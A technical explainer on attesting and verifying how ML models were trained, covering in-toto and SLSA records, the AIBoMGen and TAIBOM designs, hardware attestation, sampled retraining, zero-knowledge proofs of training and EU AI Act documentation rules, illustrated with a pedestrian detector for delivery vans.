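Even then, the signer may be wrong about the run. The engineer who left the old path in the configuration would have signed a statement that listed version 3.2 in a declared field, but an observed field would have shown 3.1.

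## Attestations issued by the training platform

The service that runs a training job can record which files the run used, so it is better placed than the engineer to detect an old path in the configuration. Developers of ordinary software can already get signed records from the services that build their programs, and in 2023 Google proposed that model developers use such records too.

### Build attestations in ordinary software

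A build turns source code into a package that people can install, often in several steps on different machines. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes how attackers exploited a gap between steps at Linux Mint, a free operating system. They broke into its web server and redirected downloads to an altered disk image. The developers had signed every package in the image, but users had no working check on the image as a whole.

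The in-toto framework connects the steps. Whoever carries out a step signs a link, which records the command and the digests of the input files (materials) and output files (products). Here are two simplified links for the pedestrian detector, with invented digests.

```
link "train"      signed by the training platform
  materials   street-scenes 3.2        2f96b0
              public detector 2.0      e3507a
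              finetune.yaml            61c8d4
  products    detector.safetensors     c41d7e

link "convert"    signed by the van maker
  materials   detector.safetensors     c41d7e
  products    detector-small           f02b95
```

The digest c41d7e is listed as a product of training and a material of conversion, so the two links match. If somebody had swapped the weights between the steps, the digests would differ. The links also give the van maker a signed record connecting the converted file in the van to the file that training produced.

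The project's owner signs a plan called a layout, which lists the required steps, the keys that may sign each one and how files must pass between steps. The detector's layout would include a rule that the conversion must start from the product of "train". The customer's software checks the layout's signature and expiry date, then the links, then the files. A thief who steals the van maker's conversion key can forge only the conversion step, but one who steals the project owner's key can write a new layout and control everything. In their own analysis, Torres-Arias and colleagues found that in-toto could have addressed between 83% and 100% of past attacks, depending on the deployment. CNCF (2025), a foundation that hosts open-source infrastructure projects, has since given in-toto its highest maturity rating.

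If the supplier signs its own "train" link, the van maker still has to trust the supplier, and in-toto's designers treat a dishonest signer like a stolen key. SLSA, the framework that grades software builds, therefore emphasizes who writes the record.

SLSA's *Build* defines three levels. At level 1, the build system writes a record of how it made the package, but the record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, so falsifying it takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. At level 3, the platform must also prevent runs from influencing one another and prevent the user's build steps from accessing its signing key. The current specification, SLSA 1.2, has one track for builds and another for source code, but none for datasets.

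### Training as a build

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to Google's models. It treats training as a build, with the model code, training framework and datasets as sources and dependencies, and the model as the finished package. The table below matches the fields of a SLSA build record to the detector's training run.

| Field | In an ordinary build | In the detector's training run |
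|---|---|---|
| Builder | the build service | the training platform |
| Build type | the template for the steps | the platform's fine-tuning workflow |
| External parameters | the user's choices, such as the code repository and branch | the code repository, dataset name and configuration file |
| Internal parameters | the service's own settings | the machines the platform assigned |
| Resolved dependencies | the exact code commit and downloaded libraries | the commit, plus digests of the dataset, base model and container image |
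| Subject | the package | the weights file, c41d7e |
| By-products | logs | logs and error measurements |

SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted, because the user of the platform sets them, and requires whoever relies on the record to check them. If the van maker ordered a detector trained on street-scenes 3.2, its software should reject an attestation that lists any other dataset or includes a parameter the software does not recognise. For the builder, the van maker instead has to decide in advance whether to trust it, and that includes the people and hardware behind the service as well as its software.

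Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches an attestation to its subject by digest alone, so the attestation still applies if the van maker renames the weights file.

SLSA requires only a "best effort" at listing dependencies, even at level 3, so the list cannot prove that the test images were not used in training.

### Where training differs from a build

Software builds are usually short and cheap. A service can run one on an isolated machine, and a developer who finds a mistake can start again. Training a large model may take weeks, pass through several systems and include unscripted steps. It also needs GPUs or similar chips, which make a job harder to isolate. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that these differences make the higher SLSA levels particularly difficult to reach for models.

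When the detector's job crashes at adjustment 31,000 and restarts, the platform can treat the training before and after the crash as separate builds, with the checkpoint as the output of the first and an input to the second. Without matching digests for the checkpoint, an attacker could replace it while the job was down, and the platform would continue training an altered model. Chaudhuri and colleagues prefer to sign every checkpoint of a long job on shared machines, but their signing software leaves this off by default because checkpoints can be huge and signing them can delay the run.

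People also change training runs while they are in progress. At level 3, the external parameters must be complete, meaning the user cannot influence the build in any other way. An engineer who halves the learning rate at pass 20 influences it outside those parameters. Some training libraries even let people load new data or code into a running job, because starting over is so expensive. A platform could require the engineer to stop the job and start a new one from the last checkpoint with the new setting. This would produce a clear record, but every change would interrupt training.

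Some training data does not exist when the job starts. If the detector's program flips and crops street images at random, the code, the images and the random seed determine the results, so an attestation covering those three also covers the altered images. Human ratings are harder to handle. Developers of language models often ask people to rate a checkpoint's answers, then adjust the weights to favour the answers those people liked. A platform can store the ratings and compute their digest as they arrive, but it cannot observe whether a rater was careless or malicious. Chaudhuri and colleagues still recommend recording this step, so that developers can find the affected models if someone later discovers bad ratings.

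The lack of exact repeatability matters most, because it removes the usual check on a dishonest builder. With ordinary software, an in-toto layout can require several parties to perform the same step and report the same digests. SLSA also accepts a later rebuild that produces an identical result as a basis for a level 2 record. Two honest runs of the same training job would normally fail both tests because their weights would differ slightly. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* concludes that an auditor cannot be sure that a set of weights came from a given set of inputs. A training platform can attest to what happened during a run, but the auditor cannot check that attestation by repeating the run.

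A platform also needs a reliable way to find out what the training program read. Chaudhuri and colleagues discuss three:

- **Logging in the software that loads data and saves checkpoints.** This misses any file that the program reads by another route.
- **Searching the storage system's own logs.** These cover every file access, but it is often hard to work out which model an access belonged to.
- **Running the job in a sandbox.** The user lists the inputs and outputs, and the platform blocks access to everything else.

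They describe the sandbox as the ideal, but an organisation would have to make all its teams use it. In 2024, Google was exploring the storage logs for its own models.

### AIBoMGen: a platform that runs the job and signs the record

AIBoMGen, the prototype that Vandendriessche and colleagues published in January 2026, is close to the sandbox approach and stricter in one respect, since users cannot supply their own training program. A job goes through five steps:

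1. An engineer uploads a model, a dataset and settings, such as the number of passes and the batch size, through a web interface. The engineer has no other access to the machines.
2. A scheduler gives the job to a worker, which downloads the files into an isolated container.
3. The worker runs the platform's own training program and records the settings, the container image, the use of computing resources and the measurements.
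4. The worker computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs, lists them in an in-toto link and signs it.
5. The worker writes an ML-BOM in CycloneDX format that refers to the link, signs that too, and uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

The platform produces both an ML-BOM and a signed link for every job because they record different things. The ML-BOM describes the model, its data and its software in a format other companies' tools can read. The link ties specific inputs to specific outputs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) draws the same distinction for software, where a bill of materials records what the software contains but not how someone made a change. CycloneDX's formulation can describe the steps, but in AIBoMGen the signed link is what connects the dataset's digest to the weights.

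A customer can ask the platform to check the ML-BOM together with its link, the link alone, a single file against the link, or all the stored files at once. These checks are convenient, but they rely on the platform to verify its own work. The van maker would do better to get the platform's public key through a separate channel and run the same checks on its own computers.

Vandendriessche and colleagues timed the process by running small TensorFlow jobs on one computer with a single NVIDIA RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card.

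| Passes through the data | Training | Writing the record | Record time as a share of training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 s | 0.39 s | 3.0% |
| 10 | 23.9 s | 0.35 s | 1.5% |
| 25 | 58.5 s | 0.39 s | 0.7% |
| 50 | 114.7 s | 0.38 s | 0.3% |
| 100 | 230.8 s | 0.38 s | 0.2% |

Writing the record takes about the same time whether the job makes 5 passes or 100, because the worker writes it once, after training. This is good evidence that the method does not slow down small jobs. It is weaker evidence about large jobs, because hashing time depends on the size of the files, and the timing test varied only the number of passes. If the detector's 120,000 images averaged half a megabyte, one processor could hash all 60 GB in about a minute at one gigabyte per second, which would still be negligible next to several hours of training.

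The worker computes the digests after training, so they describe the input files as they stand at the end, and the files may have changed since the program read them. This risk is small for a four-minute job in a locked-down container, but it could be greater for a job that runs for weeks and receives new data during training. For a job like that, a platform would need to compute each digest as the program reads the file.

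### Why users cannot run their own code

If AIBoMGen ran the supplier's own program inside the worker, that program could report false measurements, replace files before the worker computed their digests, or otherwise interfere with the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues therefore allow only workflows that the platform's operators have approved. These currently cover classification and regression on tables and images, all in TensorFlow. The prototype could not train the pedestrian detector, because it does not support object detection and the supplier has its own training code.

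SLSA level 3 is less restrictive. Users run whatever build steps they like, and the platform keeps the signing key away from them. For training, this would protect the record from forgery, but the supplier could still mislead the van maker with a record in which every entry was true. Suppose the supplier's program opens street-scenes 3.2, ignores the images and writes out weights that the supplier prepared elsewhere and hid in another input file. The platform would correctly attest that this program, given this dataset, produced these weights. Somebody would have to read the program at the recorded commit to discover the trick.

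With a fixed workflow, the van maker needs only one review of the training program to cover every job. Working from SLSA, Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly argue that a high level of assurance for models will require "custom reusable trainers", run in an environment that the person who starts the job does not control.

Developers who want to use a new framework or training method have to wait until the operators have examined and added it. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that trusted execution environments, which isolate running code inside the processor, could eventually let users run more of their own programs. They considered recording jobs in existing notebooks and training systems, but rejected the idea because some steps would go unobserved. Other tools allow such gaps but label them. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes one, kBs-aibom, which generates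 ML-BOMs for training jobs and marks entries as declared, inferred or unresolved, with a pointer to the evidence.

An attacker could also get around the ban on user code by uploading a starting model that contains code. Model files for Keras, TensorFlow's higher-level interface, can include a "Lambda layer", which holds code that runs when a program loads the model. AIBoMGen uses Keras's safe loading mode to block this, but its developers warn that the protection may fail if someone bypasses that mode. They recommend considering Safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable code.

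### What AIBoMGen does not detect

The paper's abstract states that AIBoMGen reliably detects unauthorised changes to all artifacts. The digests and signatures make this true for changes made after signing, as long as the signing key is safe. Most of the remaining threats that Vandendriessche and colleagues list arise before signing or inside the platform.

The platform would reject a corrupted archive, but it would accept poisoned data in a valid format, such as 120,000 images in which an attacker had removed the bounding boxes around every pedestrian in a yellow coat.

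Each record covers a single training job, so the supplier can also bring in undisclosed data through the base model. The supplier could train a detector elsewhere on 20,000 images copied from a competitor, upload it as the "base model" and run one short pass over street-scenes 3.2, and the record would be accurate for that job. If the public release has a published digest, the van maker could catch this by comparing it with the base model's digest. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave the automatic linking of successive records to future work.

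A stolen signing key would be the most damaging failure. AIBoMGen signs everything with one key pair, so a thief could produce convincing records, in any customer's name, for jobs that never took place. The prototype also lacks a transparency log, where the operators might notice signatures they had not made. The developers propose keeping keys in dedicated security hardware, replacing them regularly and eventually giving each organisation its own key. Separate keys would limit the damage from a theft, but the van maker should check carefully who holds them. If the supplier can sign without the platform, the signature no longer shows that the platform observed the job.

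An attacker who breaks out of a container could alter the training process, and a flaw in the web interface or the worker's software could let someone produce a model without a record. The ML-BOM does not yet include digests of the platform's own programs, so a customer could not tell from it whether someone had modified the worker. Adding those digests would help detect accidental changes and some attacks, but a modified worker could report the original worker's digest.

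### TAIBOM: statements that cross company boundaries

AIBoMGen covers only training, but the detector's history starts at an annotation firm and ends in a van. TAIBOM, which Safronov and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a way to connect signed statements from all these places. It defines a type of record for each kind of artifact and links them by digest:

```
system in the van
├── inference code
└── configuration
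    └── weights
        └── trained system
            ├── training code ── SBOM ── known vulnerabilities
            └── data pack
                ├── day images
                └── night images
```

The annotation firm could sign the records for the images, the supplier those for the training code and weights, and the van maker the one for the finished system. If an image library turned out to be flawed, or a set of images was withdrawn, the van maker could then follow the links upward to find the affected vans.

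TAIBOM and AIBoMGen differ most in their evidence for the link between training data and model weights. AIBoMGen's operators can sign that link because their software ran the training job. TAIBOM can record the link and protect it with a signature, but it does not require an independent party to have observed the training. If the supplier signs a statement that names the wrong dataset, all later statements will inherit the mistake. An attestation from a platform like AIBoMGen could support the "trained system" record in TAIBOM, so the two designs would work well together.

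Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" in their title does not mean secure, since the scheme depends on honest dataset providers and sound signing authorities. Their comparison table nevertheless says TAIBOM offers "data poisoning detection", although comparing digests can reveal only images altered after the annotation firm signed them. TAIBOM also has no procedure for withdrawing statements once a component proves to be compromised.

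For very large datasets, the designers suggest signing digests of only a sample of the data. This saves time but makes the check much weaker. If the sample covers 1% of a dataset's blocks and an attacker alters ten blocks at random, the chance of catching at least one is about 10%. An attacker who can see which blocks the signed list covers will alter only the others. Hashing the full dataset may be practical, because a hundred processors could hash a petabyte in under three hours at the speed assumed above.

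There is less evidence for TAIBOM than for AIBoMGen. Safronov and colleagues compare its features with those of model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX in four use cases, but report no timings or trials. Some of the comparison is also unfair to the older formats. They criticise SPDX for having no way to distinguish training data from test data, although SPDX 3.0 had introduced separate relationships for them in 2024.

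### The claim for the pedestrian detector

Suppose a testing laboratory runs a platform like AIBoMGen, extended to support object detection and training on several GPUs, and the supplier trains the detector there. The van maker receives the weights, the signed link and the ML-BOM. It checks both signatures with the laboratory's public key and confirms that the weights have the digest c41d7e.

The van maker then has to find out what the other digests refer to. The platform may list 2f96b0 under the name "street-scenes 3.2", but the supplier could have typed that name when it uploaded the files. The analyst who counted the night images should therefore compute the digest of the copy used for the count and compare it with the one in the link. If the engineer left the old path in place when preparing the upload, the link will contain the digest of version 3.1, and the comparison will fail even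 though the signature is valid. The van maker should make the same comparison for the base model, using a digest from its publisher.

Because the platform creates a record for every job, the laboratory could also tell the van maker how many detectors the supplier had trained there, which no single attestation would show. If the supplier trained twenty, the van maker can ask how the other nineteen performed. The count would exclude any detectors that the supplier trained on its own machines.

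*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* warns against treating build attestations or ML-BOMs as automatic proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements. The wording in the safety case should therefore stay close to what the laboratory's platform could observe. CoSAI's pattern for provenance claims, which names the model, the process, the inputs and the party making the statement, gives the following:

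> Job run-0512 produced the weights file with SHA-256 digest c41d7e using the laboratory's approved fine-tuning workflow. The testing laboratory attests that the job's inputs were the base model with digest e3507a, the dataset with digest 2f96b0 and the configuration file with digest 61c8d4.

The van maker can add, on its own authority, that e3507a is the public object detector 2.0 and that 2f96b0 is the set of 120,000 images its analyst examined. It should also state that the claim assumes the laboratory alone controlled its signing key, nobody had tampered with the platform, and the approved workflow trained on the files it received. If the supplier ran the platform itself, the claim would have to end "as attested by the supplier", and all three assumptions would be about the company whose work the van maker was trying to check.

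## Checking a training record without trusting the trainer

If the supplier runs its own training platform, the van maker can verify every signature and still have only the supplier's account of what happened. It can seek other evidence from a processor's record of which program it ran, a rerun of part of the training, or a mathematical proof that the computation was correct. These methods differ greatly in the resources they require, and each replaces trust in the supplier with another assumption.

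### Letting the processor report what ran

A trusted execution environment keeps a program in a protected part of memory that other software on the machine cannot read or change, even if the machine's owner controls that software. If the supplier trained the pedestrian detector inside one, the check would go like this:

1. The processor loads the training program and computes a digest of it, called a measurement.
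2. The program trains the detector and computes the digests of its input files and of the weights.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and these digests. The chip maker has issued a certificate for the signing key.
4. The van maker checks the signature and compares the measurement with one computed from its own copy of the program.

The processor measures the program, so a modified program could not report the original's digest, whereas a modified worker on AIBoMGen could. The van maker still has to review the program.

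*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends this idea to the stages before and after training. The system runs each stage in a trusted execution environment and signs a statement about it. Each statement works like an in-toto link but also includes the digests of the earlier statements about the input files. If the annotation firm had prepared street-scenes 3.2 this way, the supplier's training statement would contain the digest of the annotation firm's statement, so replacing the earlier statement would break the chain. A transparency log stores the statements and the files' expected digests. The van maker's software would check the signatures and files, then the processors' reports, and then follow the chain as far back as the van maker's policy requires.

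The prototype uses Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Its developers, who work at Intel, tested it by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, and BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Training overhead was under 8%, but they call this result preliminary and give no individual timings, so it is weak evidence about long runs on many GPUs. They also cite research in which similar protection for Llama 2 added less than 10% overhead. The prototype's checking service runs alongside the training job, so a sceptical customer would need to run its own copy elsewhere.

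Laminator applies the same kind of hardware to claims about a model's properties. Spoczynski and colleagues describe its output as verifiable property cards, which are model cards backed by signed evidence from the processor. With one, a supplier could show that a particular test program had given the detector a particular score. AICert, an open-source tool from Mithril Security, ties a model's weights to digests of the training code and data. It relies on a trusted platform module, a chip that records which software a computer has started. This chip does not isolate the program while it runs, so AICert users must trust more of the machine's software.

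The reliability of hardware evidence depends on the chip maker's keys and the processor's isolation. A signing key extracted from a processor would be as useful to a forger as AIBoMGen's stolen key. Spoczynski and colleagues assume the hardware has no known vulnerabilities. They also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, and physical attacks. Excluding physical attacks matters most when the trainer is the suspect, because a supplier that trains on its own machines can open them. In October 2025, researchers announced a physical attack called TEE.fail that recovered signing keys from current Intel server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The van maker could reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to train in an independent data centre.

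Spoczynski and colleagues found that limited support for attestation on GPUs was still an obstacle. The supplier trained the detector on A100s, which are older than the first NVIDIA GPUs to fully support it. An attestation report from the supplier's machines would therefore cover the program on the main processor but not the arithmetic on the GPUs.

### Retraining a sample of the run

The most direct check is to repeat the whole run, but this takes as much computation as the original training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed repeating only parts of the run, to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check the work of outside contractors in a shared training job.

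The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records the examples used in each segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints. To check a segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the recorded examples in the recorded order, and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end. The starting checkpoint must include the optimizer's internal state as well as the weights, because many optimizers base each update partly on earlier ones.

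Rounding usually prevents an exact match, so the auditor needs a measure of distance. The common choice is to square the difference between each pair of corresponding weights, add up the squares and take the square root. A distance of 0.04 means little on its own, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, divide it by the average distance that the weights moved during the segment:

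relative distance = d(rerun end, claimed end) ÷ ½ [d(rerun end, start) + d(claimed end, start)]

If the original segment and the rerun both moved the weights by 2.0 and ended 0.04 apart, the relative distance is 0.02. The auditor accepts the segment if this distance is below a chosen tolerance. The auditor can set the tolerance by rerunning honest segments several times and measuring how much the results vary. The auditor will reject honest trainers if the tolerance is too tight and accept false segments if it is too loose.

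Suppose the supplier saves a checkpoint every 625 adjustments, which divides the detector's 56,250 adjustments into n = 90 segments. The van maker picks k = 9 of them at random and retrains those, at a tenth of the cost of the full run. If exactly one segment is false, the chance of picking it is k/n, or 10%. If f segments are false, the chance of picking at least one is

1 − (n−f)/n × (n−f−1)/(n−1) × … × (n−f−k+1)/(n−k+1)

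The chance of detection is 67% with ten false segments and 98% with thirty. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a supplier that invented much of the run, but unlikely to catch one that altered a single segment. The formula assumes that retraining a false segment always exposes it.

The supplier must fix all the segments before it learns which ones the van maker will pick. Under *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer builds a Merkle tree from the checkpoints of each pass through the data and publishes the top digest. The random choice then depends on a number that did not exist when the digest was published, such as the digest of the next block in a public blockchain. The trainer can delete the checkpoints that were not chosen, which saves a lot of storage for large models. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for outsourced training, also fixes the starting model, the dataset and the order of the batches before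 the provider begins.

Other researchers showed that dishonest trainers could forge records that passed the early proof-of-learning checks. Those checks were also meant to stop only forgers who used less computing than honest training requires. Choi and colleagues wanted to catch a trainer with a large budget who had really trained the model but lied about the data.

The scheme derives the random seed from the dataset. The trainer hashes every example, then hashes those digests together with a number it chooses, and the result determines the starting weights and the data order. Changing a single bit of one example gives a completely different order, so the trainer can't substitute another dataset afterwards and claim the same run. For a fine-tuned model such as the detector, the base model supplies most of the starting weights, so the seed mainly fixes the order.

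Choi and colleagues also found a test that requires no retraining. Just after a language model has trained on a piece of text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the effect then fades. The auditor can measure this at each checkpoint:

memorization = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

For examples that the trainer really used in a segment, the average should peak at the checkpoint immediately after it.

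The main experiment used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in 18 segments. The same memorization pattern appeared in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have up to a billion weights. Testing 1% of the examples took about 1.3% of the computation used for training, not counting any retraining. The method could tell honest segments from ones in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the claimed data.

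It could not detect extra data the trainer had kept secret, because the auditor has no examples to test. Retraining did expose a segment in which 5% undeclared program code had been added to the web text, but the auditor has to choose the right segment. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, so the method can't rule out a copyrighted book or a planted backdoor. The auditor also needs the training data, the code and suitable hardware. The detector would be harder to check than GPT-2 because it trains on every image thirty times. Choi and colleagues expect that the memorization tests may need changes for image models trained over many passes.

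A tolerance leaves room for small, deliberate changes to the weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, avoid this by controlling the rounding differences between machines, so that an honest rerun gives identical weights and the auditor can compare digests. The auditor must still repeat the whole training run. In one small test, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5.

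In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) moved the recomputation to the trainer's machines. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights at every adjustment and replays about 1% of the adjustments, chosen at random. The outside verifier only has to check the resulting certificate. The chance of missing all f false adjustments is 0.99^f, or about 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. They tested the software on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It caught substituted, added and omitted data almost every time at the levels needed for an effective poisoning attack, and it detected additions much better than Choi and colleagues' method. Training the largest model took at most 19% longer.

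The low overhead comes with a strong assumption. The checking program runs on a computer that the trainer controls, so the method works only if the trainer can't imitate or alter the program. Liu and Sharma's practical version relies on disguising the program's code to prevent this, but a determined supplier would have plenty of time to try to get past the disguise. A trusted execution environment would give firmer protection. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a fine-tuning system that uses one. The system records digests of intermediate results during training and later recomputes a random sample of those results inside trusted hardware. This added 11–36% to training time. For a model with 14 billion weights, it also required 179–304 GB of storage for every 2,048 examples.

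### Proving the computation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a supplier convince the van maker that it trained the model correctly, without revealing the data or the weights. The proof covers every step, so catching an error does not depend on which steps the van maker happens to sample. The van maker also does not have to trust a chip maker, because the proof's security rests on mathematical problems with no known efficient solution.

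The supplier first publishes commitments, short fingerprints that fix the data and weights but keep them secret. Its software then expresses the training step as equations between whole numbers. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a long sum. The two sides can check a sum of a billion terms with the sumcheck protocol, which halves the number of terms in each round and so reduces the claim to a single value in 30 rounds. In every round, the supplier sends a short polynomial, and the van maker tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at most at two points, and there are about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, so a false one has almost no chance of passing. Operations such as square roots do not fit this pattern, so the software looks them up in a table known to both sides.

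Most early systems covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) then proved training steps for a neural network with 10 million weights. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), handled an image classifier of similar size. Kaizen's proving time in the table below comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

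The largest models used in proofs of training so far have 13 billion weights. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved fine-tuning steps that used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgul, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes another system for this kind of fine-tuning, which can combine the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for the run.

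| System | Model | Time to prove one training step |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL, 2023 | 10 million weights | under 1 second for 64 examples |
| Kaizen, 2024 | 10 million weights | about 15 minutes |
| zkLoRA, 2025 | 3 to 13 billion weights, with LoRA | 122–249 seconds for one example, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, 2025 | size not stated, with LoRA | 16.8–31.2 seconds |

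These times show that proving is far slower than training, but they do not rank the systems, which use different networks, hardware and security settings. Proving the detector's 56,250 adjustments would take more than a year and a half at Kaizen's speed, which was measured on a network with only about a quarter as many weights. For the slowest model that Liao and colleagues tested, the proof and commitments together took about 13 minutes per step. If the software made new commitments at every step, a run of 10,000 steps would take about three months on one GPU. Checking a proof took less than four seconds.

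Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on zkLoRA, measured the zkLoRA software again in 2026. With an input of 2,048 tokens, proving one step took 253 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights and 327 seconds for one with 13 billion. They report that the proof for the smaller model took about 11,000 times as long as the ordinary step, compared with a factor of about a thousand for the original zkLoRA results. The higher factor implies an ordinary step of 23 milliseconds, but the GPU would need nearly 200 milliseconds for a full step even at its maximum speed, so the two timings may not cover the same amount of work.

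Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that developers could prove the training of even the largest models. Their design depends on observing the traffic between machines through a network tap or an attested network card, so it still requires some trust in hardware. They leave some problems open, including how to build taps that can keep up with the network's full speed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively favours recomputing random samples on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

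Zero-knowledge proofs have other practical limits. They hide the data but not the training procedure, which the verifier has to know. The software also converts the model's weights to whole numbers or a similar format, so the van maker would have to confirm that the proof applies to the weights it received. Programming mistakes can also make a proof unreliable even when the mathematics is sound. Xia and colleagues tested a public version of zkLLM, which proves that a model produced a given output. They found that it still accepted a proof after somebody had changed the weights, because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim.

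### When the data arises during training

In reinforcement learning, the model helps create its own training data. For example, a language model answers 500 mathematics questions, a program scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted model then writes the next set of answers.

Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training because their method takes its seed from a dataset that exists in advance. Recomputation is also harder, because when the auditor generates the answers again, a tiny rounding difference can change one word and the rest of the answer may then change too. The trainer could store the answers so that the auditor only has to repeat the adjustments, but the auditor would then need separate evidence that the model wrote those answers at that point in the run. The scores are also hard to reproduce if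 they came from people, or from an outside service that has since changed.

A cryptographic proof would have to cover how the model wrote its answers as well as how it was adjusted. Xia and colleagues list a top speed of 174 tokens per minute for DeepProve, a system that proves what a model wrote, running on the 124-million-weight GPT-2. At that speed, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take two days. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, and at that speed the same answers would take under three hours. Training may need thousands of such rounds, each followed by an adjustment that also needs a proof.

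### A correct run can still produce a poor detector

A flawless proof of the training run, like an accurate record, would not show whether the training was adequate. If the annotators overlooked children standing between parked cars, retraining would not reveal the problem, because the auditor would use the same labels. Retraining would also repeat any bug in the software. If the training framework silently drops the smallest bounding boxes, it does so in both the supplier's run and the auditor's, so the weights match.

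Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished model performs instead of proving the training run. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test material, and the trainer proves the resulting score. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long training lasted.

The van maker already has the weights, so it can run its own tests without any cryptography, but the order of events is worth copying. If it records the digest c41d7e before choosing its test images, the supplier cannot have tuned that version of the detector to them. If the van maker then tests 3,000 independent night scenes, each with one pedestrian, and the detector finds them all, it could say with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than about one pedestrian in a thousand under those conditions.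 The result would not cover driving in snow if none of the test images showed a snowy street.

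## What regulators and safety arguments ask of training records

The van maker can specify in its contract what the pedestrian detector's training record must contain. For some systems the law also sets a minimum, and an assessor reviewing a safety case needs the record to support particular claims. The European Union's rules are detailed, but they mostly require companies to describe how they trained a model and seldom require them to prove it.

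### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as "high-risk" if it is a safety component of certain regulated products listed in Annex I or has one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, a page from its online edition of the Act, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The documentation must allow authorities to judge whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

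The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe the development steps, any pre-trained systems from third parties, and the computing resources used for training. Where relevant, it must also explain where the training data came from, how it selected, labelled and cleaned them, and how it tested the result. Annex IV does not mention digests, code commits or random seeds, or prescribe a file format. The supplier could probably cover the selection of street images in a paragraph about dashboard cameras and blurred frames, even if nobody could trace that paragraph to the raw frames. The people responsible for testing must date and sign their reports, but Annex IV does not require a signature on the description of the training data.

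The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, citing the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

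The delivery van will stay largely outside these rules even then. The Act leaves road vehicles and aircraft to their own safety laws, and the 2026 regulation added machinery to that group. Lawmakers must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws, but the documentation duty does not bind the van maker directly.

The situation would be different if the supplier also sold the detector to a traffic light manufacturer that used it to hold cars back while somebody is crossing. Annex III covers safety components in road traffic management, so the traffic light system would probably be high-risk. Under the 2026 regulation, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so the same detector would not have one if a shop used it to count customers.

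The traffic light company would depend on the supplier for most of the training history. Article 25 of the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information the supplier will provide, and the European Parliament and Council have now made breaches punishable by fines. A publisher that releases a component under a free and open-source licence has no such duty, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the detector's base model has such a licence, the supplier may have to document it from whatever the model's publisher chose to disclose.

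For most uses in Annex III, including road traffic, the provider assesses its own compliance. Independent assessors, known as notified bodies, deal mainly with biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Authorities can demand the documentation and the datasets later, but a false statement about the training data could go unnoticed until they do.

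Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years, but it does not list the datasets among the things to keep. If the supplier deleted the images after three years, an authority could still read the description of street-scenes 3.2 but could not check it against the images. Article 12, on "record-keeping", does not require keeping the datasets either, because it concerns logs of the system's operation after training.

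### General-purpose models and the public summary

Large language models and other general-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give other documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems, and publish a summary of the training content.

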